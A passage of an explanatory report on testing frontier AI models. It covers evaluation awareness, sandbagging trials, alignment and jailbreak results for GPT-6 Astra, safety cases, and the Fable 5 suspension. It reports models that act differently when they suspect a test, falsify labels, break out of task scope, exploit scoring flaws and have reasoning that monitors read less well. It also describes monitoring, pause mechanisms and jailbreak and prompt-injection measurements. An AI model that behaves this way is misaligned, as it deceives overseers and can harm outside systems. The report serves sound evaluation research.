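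Sandbagging could also arise by accident. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains a model not to refuse but penalises only open refusals, so the model learns to answer badly instead. Trials could reproduce such accidents, and the resulting flaws would probably resemble natural ones more closely than a password lock does.

Another option is to test a method on old models whose natural flaws have since been discovered. OpenAI did this when it checked whether its deployment simulation would have exposed calculator hacking. The flaw was real, but the analysts already knew what they were looking for. Somebody had also already managed to find these flaws, so a method may detect them more often than it would detect flaws that remain unknown.

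### How researchers measure awareness of a test

None of these trials fully accounts for a model that recognises it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness" and measure it in several ways.

| Method | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model whether a conversation is a test | Whether it can tell when asked | Whether it considers the question unprompted |
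| Search its written reasoning | Suspicions that it writes down | Suspicions that it doesn't write down, or words in an unfamiliar way |
| Train a probe on its activations | Whether its internal activity differs between tests and real use | Whether the difference affects what it does |
| Add or remove a cue and compare behaviour | Whether the cue changes what it does | Cues that nobody thought to vary |

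*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) used the first method on 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. Given one item from a test and one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test item as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, June 2026) reported that the group Neo Research had found the ability to recognise tests in two leading Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

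Models also mention, without being asked, that they might be in a test. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), part of a wider project with Apollo Research, tracked the company's o3 model through a stage of reinforcement learning that aimed only at capability and came before any safety training. The share of samples in which o3 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests and stayed at zero on capability tests.

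OpenAI also tracked a broader behaviour, "metagaming", which means reasoning about graders, rewards or monitoring that are not part of the situation described to the model. Metagaming increased on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in one test metagaming became more common while the length of the reasoning hardly changed.

Searching written reasoning for such thoughts was laborious. During training, o3 came to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be judging it. A search for the word "test" would have missed these, and researchers had to read many samples to work out what o3 meant. Such thoughts seem rare in real use. OpenAI confirmed them in about 0.03% of replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic, although this again counts only what models write down.

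### Better behaviour, or better recognition

A model's awareness that it is being tested matters most when a developer reports that training has improved the model's behaviour. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained o3 to reason about a set of rules against covert action, such as lying to a user or secretly breaking an instruction. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that the rate of covert action across a wide range of tests fell from 13% to 0.4%.

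The model's reasoning also often mentioned that it might be in a test. Schoen and colleagues varied this awareness and found that the model took fewer covert actions when it was aware than when it was not. They concluded that awareness might account for part of the improvement.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the tests it takes for real situations and in none of those it recognises as tests. If the share it recognises rises from 20% to 80%, the measured rate of misbehaviour falls from 8% to 2%, even though its behaviour in real use would be unchanged. For o3, recognition alone would have to explain a 97% reduction. That seems a lot, so the training probably did some good, but the tests can't show how much.

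OpenAI ran into the same difficulty in its later work on o3. In one test, the model records measurements that exceed a limit and is under pressure to falsify the log. From the end of capability training to release, misbehaviour in this test fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to act well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about being graded.

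Behaviour does not always improve as awareness rises, either. In a test of sandbagging, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% over the same period, while misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. A model can notice that it is being graded and still guess wrongly what the grader wants.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can test the effect of its awareness of being tested more directly. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, describes such an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. Anthropic identified features that had grown stronger during alignment training, including one for fake or suspicious content, and suppressed them one at a time. Suppressing some of them made the model mention tests less often and misbehave more. This is good evidence that awareness had improved its test results, though suppressing a feature may also have side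 effects unrelated to awareness.

### GPT-5.5's perfect score

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging. Apollo led the model to understand that a high score might cause its developer to remove the ability or block its release. GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on both versions of a question-and-answer test and 99.6% on a related task. In 52% of the samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's reasoning that it suspected an alignment test, compared with 0% in the controls.

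The scores show only that GPT-5.5 did not hold back in these tests. A model that suspects its honesty is being tested has a reason to answer honestly, so GPT-5.5 might still hold back in other situations.

The controls for this kind of test reverse the incentive. In the version that OpenAI used on o3, the model learned in one condition that scoring above a threshold would block its release, and in the other that scoring below it would. In both conditions, the model was told openly that it was in an evaluation. If Apollo's controls for GPT-5.5 worked the same way, the 0% means that the model suspected a test of its alignment only when it could gain by doing badly, not that it mistook the controls for real use.

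The model showed suspicion on 52% of the questions, but this may not have changed its answers. The remaining 48% offer some reassurance, since the model also answered those correctly, without any clear sign that it suspected a trap. This would be stronger evidence if researchers could be sure that models write down every suspicion. Apollo could do this analysis only because OpenAI gave it access to the model's reasoning, which most outside testers never see. Without that access, Apollo could have reported only the perfect score.

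### Knowing what a test is for

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in real use at OpenAI. It looked at long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations.

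The largest gaps were in the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. For example, an agent that encounters a warning and thinks it is being tested for persistence might continue when it should stop. Hsu and Arnesen tried changing the models' beliefs directly. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the true purpose substantially improved its results, and telling it a false purpose made them substantially worse.

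*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), seems at first to contradict this. In one environment designed to tempt models to cheat, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. With the same line, the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

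But that line revealed the test's purpose as well as its existence, so Hsu and Arnesen's finding may explain the change. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative. They still cast doubt on Fable 5.2's low overall cheating rate on peralice's benchmark, about 10% compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 did exploit a scoring flaw in an ordinary programming task that nobody had built as a trap.

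Given these results, it is risky to use a single adjustment to correct a score for the model's awareness of being tested. A tester would have to know what purpose the model infers for the test, and whether that inference makes it more or less careful.

### More realistic tests

Developers can make a test harder to recognise by removing details that give it away, such as invented company names or files that nobody would keep. They can also build tests from real failures, as OpenAI did after its long-running model misbehaved in internal use.

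To check that a test is realistic enough, though, evaluators have to compare the model's behaviour in the test with its behaviour in the real situation. Hsu and Arnesen could do this because ordinary agents encounter warnings and restrictions every day. Nobody can do it for situations that have never occurred or would be too dangerous to allow, which are often the ones tests are meant to cover. OpenAI points out another weakness of tests based on real failures. If developers turn every failure they catch into a test and train until the model passes, they may favour a model that behaves well only where it expects to be caught.

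Making tests more realistic would also fail against a model that assumed every situation might be a test. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) discusses a misaligned model that behaves well until it is sure it is in real use, and suggests making real use look more like a test so that the model is never sure. This is only a proposal so far, and Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest a possible drawback. If agents handle warnings worse when they think they are in a test of something else, making their everyday work look like a test could make them less safe.

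### Replaying real traffic

Deployment simulation avoids much of the problem because it uses real conversations up to the point where the new model replies, so the model has little reason to suspect a test. The method works less well for agents, because testers must simulate the tools and files, and a tool that behaves oddly could make the model suspect a test.

OpenAI still considers traditional tests crucial for extreme situations that rarely arise in ordinary use. For instance, replayed conversations about homework and recipes would rarely reveal sandbagging in a test of weapons knowledge.

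Outsiders mostly can't use the method because companies usually can't share private conversations. In a companion article, OpenAI considers whether public collections of chats could replace them. Public chats would let other people repeat the test, but they may differ from a product's current traffic in age, subject and users, and would then predict its failure rates less accurately.

### Adversarial auditing

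In its December 2026 account of how it measures alignment, OpenAI discusses evaluation awareness as a problem for its fixed tests in particular. Adversarial auditing instead relies on auditors who look for failures and can investigate anything strange.

If a cue might reveal the test, an auditor can change it and try again, which a fixed test doesn't allow. But the model may still recognise the audit as a test. An auditor who sees only the model's replies, as Marks and colleagues' fourth team did, can't tell a well-behaved model from one that has guessed it is being tested.

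Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why outsiders need more than a brief look at the finished model: models may recognise that they are being evaluated, severe risks may arise during internal use before any release, and safety depends partly on a company's procedures. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. The o3 results support this, because only people with access to the checkpoints and the model's reasoning could see the rise from 2% to 20.6%.

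One of the embedded assessments that OpenAI announced in November 2026 is an audit of the company's alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to examine how well those tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by a shortcut). Running the tests on both sound models and models with planted flaws would let the project report hit rates and false-alarm rates. Embedded staff could also check whether the models had recognised the tests.

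## Case reports of testing during training and before release

Developers usually release a model with a system card, a document that describes how they tested the model and what safeguards they added. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a useful case study because, before the model's release on 3 September 2026, testing helped to slow its training and limited how OpenAI's own staff could use it.

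### A pause in training

In July 2026, during one of OpenAI's internal cyber tests, unreleased models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not among them, but the incident changed the conditions under which OpenAI trained it. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately paused research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, then reviewed the jobs one by one. It moved untrusted code into stronger sandboxes (sealed-off environments), cut riskier jobs off from the internet and removed shared services that might have had weaknesses. It is also building automated attacks to red-team these barriers continuously.

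On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, for which its policy requires safeguards during development. From then on it monitored all use of Astra with tools, and many jobs stayed paused until they met the new rules. That summer OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August, while researchers looked for evidence of alignment in smaller runs.

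The monitoring starts with detectors that check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the job unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agent can do a lot in that hour, and OpenAI later shortened part of the process. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, November 2026), training now runs offline, work stops automatically if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet, and research jobs can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

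Some tests of checkpoints determine whether work may continue. Before staff could use Astra widely as a coding agent, it had to pass alignment tests that could block internal use, and then go through a restricted trial. OpenAI also tracked how often Astra's reasoning mentioned graders or monitoring during training, and found a slight increase that varied between datasets. Anthropic says it will look for problems earlier, by reviewing a representative sample of its training data and rewards for serious conflicts with Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave.

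### Rating Astra's capabilities

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. On one public benchmark, Astra got a perfect score even at its lowest reasoning setting. OpenAI suspected the score was inflated, because Astra may have learned about some of the old flaws during training. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from flaws made public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered two previously unknown flaws.

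Irregular, an outside security company, also saw a large improvement. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. But neither model solved any of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Whether this amounts to "many well-protected systems" is a matter of judgement, and OpenAI took the cautious view.

Refusals complicate such ratings because they can hide a model's abilities. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes one solution, used for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. Biology experts worked through their own scenarios with a helpful-only model and scored how much the model would help an expert or a novice.

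OpenAI also counted refusals as successes on Astra's biology benchmarks. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and refuses 20, it scores 80%. This prevents refusals from lowering the score, but a model trained to refuse more will appear more capable. Astra refused more than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes some of Astra's large gains mostly to the additional refusals. OpenAI rated Astra "High" in biology, one level below "Critical".

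### Attacks on Astra's protections

OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks without the filters that protect the public product, so the results describe only one layer of the defence. Astra did much better than Sol on the fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, but automated attackers had written those prompts specifically to break earlier GPT models, so Sol was bound to do badly. To check whether Astra had learned something more general, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that it had not used to produce training data, and the results on that half are the better evidence.

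A second test used attackers that adapted over several turns, and Astra passed only if it resisted every attempt within the budget. It did better than earlier models, but its pass rate at large budgets was still far from 100%.

OpenAI reports that Astra resists prompt injection better than Sol. Against GPT-Red, the automated attacker behind much of Astra's adversarial training, the failure rate for hidden instructions fell 18-fold, from 3.77% for Sol to 0.21% for Astra. The improvement was smaller on 1,810 attacks collected by Gray Swan, where the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell about threefold, from 27.0% to 8.5%.

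Some of this gap could come from counting 15 attempts instead of one. But if the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the success rate per attempt would be about 2.1% for Sol and 0.6% for Astra, still only a 3.5-fold improvement. The tests also differ in other ways, but the pattern is what one would expect if a model resists the attacker it was trained against better than it resists other attackers.

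### Reading the alignment results

Astra did better than Sol in nearly all of the alignment tests that compared them directly. The table shows five.

| Test | What counted as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks with a warning or access restriction | Looking for a way around it | 64% | 19% |
| Very hard cyber tasks beside an off-limits system | Attacking the off-limits system | 55.4% | 0% |
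| Realistic office work, with rules on when to ask the user | A harmful or unauthorised outcome | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Replayed coding tasks from inside OpenAI | A serious misalignment flag | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Apollo Research's simulated research task | Falsifying data labels | 36% | 0.17% |

OpenAI built the first test after Astra's training had finished, so Astra can't have trained on it. The result of the second test is harder to interpret. OpenAI designed that test after the Hugging Face incident and says that it trained Astra against cheating in general, without building copies of the test. But one would also expect a fall to exactly zero if Astra had become good at spotting traps, especially in a test where an attack would so obviously be caught.

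The UK AI Security Institute found Astra less restrained in simulations of difficult cyber challenges where the model seemed to have internet access by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious action against simulated outsiders unrelated to the task. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute could not tell how far this affected its actions. Even if it did affect them, that would be only limited reassurance, because models from other developers have wrongly described real environments as simulated before going out of scope.

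Apollo Research had three days to test a nearly final version of Astra, and could read the model's reasoning on two of them. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, but its reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

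This objection applies less to the replayed coding tasks because they come from real work. Across 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol 73, a gap too large to be chance. Astra's output expressed suspicion of a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model's output did so, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. A judging model that compared simulated runs with the originals labeled the simulation as the real one 42.6% of the time, and random guessing would give 50%.

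However, the monitor that assigned the flags relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals misbehaviour less reliably than Sol's. Flags could therefore have fallen partly because the monitor missed more misbehaviour. OpenAI nevertheless cites its alignment results as the reason it was confident in releasing a model that is harder to monitor, so the release decision depended heavily on tests that Astra often recognised as tests.

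OpenAI added misalignment monitoring, modelled on its internal system, to all public use of Astra with tools. Six days after the release, it revised the card to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

Anthropic handled dangerous capabilities differently when it released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, splitting the release in two as it had with Fable 5. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for the Mythos version. A small experiment by peralice suggested that the same doubt applies to Fable 5.2's alignment results.

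### Safety cases for training runs

The summer's pauses raised the question of what evidence a developer should need before resuming a training run. OpenAI answered in its guidelines of 28 September 2026 that each frontier reinforcement learning run should ideally have a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The aerospace, nuclear power and car industries have long used safety cases.

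Suppose a developer wants to keep training the maths tutor in an environment that also holds pupils' records. The main claim of its safety case might be that further training will not expose the records. Three smaller claims could support it: the tutor has not learned to look for private files, the sandbox would stop it if it tried, and a monitor would alert staff if the sandbox failed. Red teams can supply evidence for each by leaving private files where the tutor could find them, attacking the sandbox, and staging incidents that the monitor should catch. If each protection failed one time in ten, independently of the others, all three would fail together one time in a thousand, but a single weakness that could defeat all three could raise that figure to one in ten. A good safety case therefore also needs an argument that the protections fail independently.

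OpenAI's guidelines cover the same three layers of alignment training, containment and monitoring. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, summarises the procedure:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. Another team member writes a dissent report, which looks for gaps and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
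3. Senior leaders review the case, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.
4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time.
5. If a new discovery could invalidate the case, such as a security hole, a plan for pausing every affected run takes effect.

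The dissent report is in effect a red-team exercise against the argument itself. People who want a run to continue will tend to read ambiguous results favourably, and the report should help counter that. OpenAI also wants the leaders responsible for a run to be held accountable for its safety in their performance reviews, and auditors to have enough access to check the case.

But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI and has some interest in its models' success. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of safety cases in aviation. A safety case for training is also difficult because training is meant to change the model, whereas an aircraft stays much the same after approval.

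### GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day OpenAI published those guidelines, Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reported that tests had led the company to drop its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. A day later, 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, reported that OpenAI had paused training of its newest models as reports of unexpected behaviour by AI agents accumulated. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

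This is good evidence that alignment tests can overrule a commercial plan. It is weaker evidence that the tests are accurate, because outsiders don't know how badly GPT-6.1 did or what score would have been enough. The later release has its own difficulty, the one nostalgebraist raised about testing many checkpoints. Suppose a flawed model has a 20% chance of passing, and a developer tests three flawed versions in turn. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

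1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%.

GPT-6.2 may well be better aligned than GPT-6.1, but held-back tests would be the best evidence of that.

### What outside testers can see and publish

In November 2025, OpenAI described its usual terms for outside testers. For GPT-5, it gave them early checkpoints and versions with fewer safeguards, and it let several organisations read the model's reasoning. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results. Testers sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. Excerpts from its contracts show that the terms of the agreement were also confidential, so testers could not freely explain what had limited their work.

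Some experiments are too expensive for most outsiders to run. Before releasing the open model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained copies of it for harmful uses, to estimate what a malicious group could achieve with the weights. It asked outside experts to review the method and results rather than repeat the experiment themselves. OpenAI changed the final experiment in response to some of their suggestions and published its reasons for rejecting the others. Reviewers can catch a badly designed experiment this way, but they still depend on the developer's account of what happened.

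Little is public about the US government's part in testing Astra. OpenAI works with the US testing centre CAISI as well as the UK institute. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the government had asked for no changes after the standard joint testing, but his statement did not include the methods or results.

Testing just before release is also too late to catch some failures. Apollo Research argues that testing a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give embedded outside evaluators the same access as employees. The first agreements followed in November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms, and Apollo Research (in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026) and Transluce have published their own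 terms.

| Assessor | Subject | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what existing tests missed | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December |
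| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitoring could detect the reasoning behind it. The third claim depends on the fourth, because a clean record from internal use would be weak evidence if subversive reasoning were hard to detect. This is a real concern because OpenAI found that monitorability declined in Astra.

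Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff who take part. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models used only inside OpenAI. The unredacted findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI may not demand redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable, but Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

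NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman's promise, and Mowshowitz agrees, while welcoming the choice of assessors. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The most valuable new term may be that both Transluce and Apollo can say publicly what OpenAI refused and how that affected their conclusions. Readers need this information to interpret a report that finds nothing wrong. The ban on discussing internal-only models is a more serious limitation, because the public knows least about those models.

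### Matching the test to the claim

Good access doesn't help much if testers use a setup that cannot support their conclusion. In its guidance for outside evaluators from May 2026, OpenAI distinguishes three kinds of claim:

| Claim | Suitable setup |
|---|---|
| The model can do this | The strongest realistic harness, tools and budget |
| Model A does this better than model B | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with the same harness or fixed set of harnesses |
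| The safeguards would stop this attacker | The strongest attack that this kind of attacker could mount, including any harness the attacker could build |

The harness matters most in long tasks. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated networks when the harness condensed earlier work and kept the relevant details as the task grew longer. A tester who used a simpler harness would have underestimated what GPT-5.5 could do. But comparing a model in a specially tuned harness with another in a basic one would be unfair. METR therefore uses shared tasks and a small set of common harnesses, and it retested the models when it changed its testing software.

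The budget can matter just as much. In one of the UK institute's tests on simulated networks, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the higher limit, so that result is a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI also recommends reporting the expected cost of a success where testers can measure it. If an attempt costs $50 and works 5% of the time, a success costs $1,000 on average, which many attackers could afford.

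Tests of safeguards can understate or overstate the danger. The UK institute built a harness to strengthen the universal jailbreak it found in GPT-5.5's cyber protections. Testers who tried only simple prompts could have missed how well the attack worked over a long task. A test with a far larger budget than any plausible attacker would have would exaggerate the danger.

A high score can also be misleading if the model cheated. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a person. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting the task or its scoring, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR stopped counting those. The first estimate clearly overstated what the model had shown, though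 the second may understate its ability, since the model might have been able to do some of those tasks without cheating.

The right setting also depends on the claim being tested. In an update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, which most users get, and capability tests at the highest, to find the upper limit. Testing safety at the lowest setting is a sensible way to estimate how ordinary conversations go, but it is less useful for estimating what a determined attacker could do, since an attacker can choose whichever setting is weakest.

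OpenAI's guidance does not settle how to choose a harness for tests of misalignment. The choice is harder for these tests because a harness that lets a model work for longer may also change which kinds of unwanted behaviour appear.

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both models compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. But the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended.

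The result is strong evidence of capability, and the institute says it supports OpenAI's Critical rating. It doesn't show that the models could have got into the network without the extra access, or that a customer could make the protected versions do the same. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on this network. If Sol had the same extra access, the setup error does little to weaken the comparison between the models, though it makes the absolute result harder to interpret. Rerunning the test with the intended access would show how much the error helped.

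## Evidence from deployed models

More people use a released model, and for more kinds of work, than any test could include. Some users report failures. Developers find other failures by searching the model's traffic or by investigating after something breaks.

### How testing continues

Contests end after a few weeks, but OpenAI and Anthropic both run standing bounty programmes for jailbreaks that draw help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, considers them the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. FAR.AI tests unreleased models for many developers, but even it gets no guarantee that they will act on its findings. Developers listen, but they dispute how serious a finding is and decide alone when to fix it.

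Developers also look for failures that nobody has reported. OpenAI has models read past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse and check whether the assistant caused this. It found that the assistant in these conversations was about twice as likely to break the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. A monitor also reviews agents' reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work, so a flag only means that the agent's actions need review.

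When an agent causes damage, investigators have to reconstruct what it did. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), they need activity logs, documentation of the system, and information about the agent's tools. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI had the security firm CrowdStrike check its main findings. It also worked with the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research on an outside assessment of the models' behaviour, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

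Gray Swan, an outside tester, runs each new model release through private tests, using attacks that people already found in its public contests. It has published reports on 78 models.

An update is the most common reason to retest. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also lists monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents among the sources for new risk assessments. Suppose a teacher reports that the maths tutor gives away answers late in very long sessions. The developer could turn that report into a test in five steps:

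1. Replay the session several times, to see how often the failure recurs.
2. Decide how serious it is and how quickly to act.
3. Write variations with other subjects, wordings and session lengths.
4. Fix the tutor using some of the variations, then test it on the rest and on harmless requests.
5. Run the test again on every later version.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a dispute over the second of those steps took Claude Fable 5 off the market for more than two weeks. To prepare for jailbreaks, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before the launch. Its own staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organisations spent a total of thousands of hours attacking those safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). CyberScoop's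 *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* puts the total at 1,000 hours.

No tester found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic still warned at launch that people would find narrow jailbreaks and probably, eventually, a universal one. It therefore set its filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, and kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks.

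Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Two days later, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had got past some of the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). In their tests, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one. At least five other companies also called officials.

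Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call in which the company was given 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but no details of the threat. Early that evening, the government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

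The government was concerned about the model behind the safeguards. An official told Axios that no other model posed the same threat, because none surpassed the level Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the shutdown would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

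Anthropic replied that the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one demonstration.

Many outside experts agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has advised the US government on export controls, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation. She called the order "a misread of the research paper" in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, and argued the model had done ordinary defensive work. Dozens of security specialists signed an open letter against the controls. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, accepted that export restrictions on frontier models may sometimes be justified, but told CyberScoop they need a transparent process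 with consistent standards.

The comparison with weaker models is strong evidence that the reported results were not dangerous in themselves. But Anthropic describes the vulnerabilities as minor and already known, so the demonstration could not show whether the same method would also get Fable 5 to find flaws that no other model can. Anthropic says the method exposed no such ability, and nobody has published evidence that it did. On the public evidence, the order looks disproportionate, although it was reasonable to ask what else the method might get the model to do.

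Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026). That figure covers only this technique, not jailbreaks in general. The filter also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no rate for these false alarms, but even a low one would affect many people. If one coding request in 10,000 is an attack, a filter that catches 99% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless requests would flag 99 attacks and 9,999 harmless requests out of a million. Each false alarm does fairly little harm because Opus 4.8 answers in Fable 5's place, but the user gets a weaker model than the one they paid for.

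According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that Anthropic also agreed to collaborate with the government on future releases. By then, at the government's request, OpenAI had limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners.

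### Grading a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious the finding was. Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, which gives points for four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | It significantly speeds up experts |
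| Breadth: how many kinds of attack it works for | One vulnerability | Many targets and techniques |
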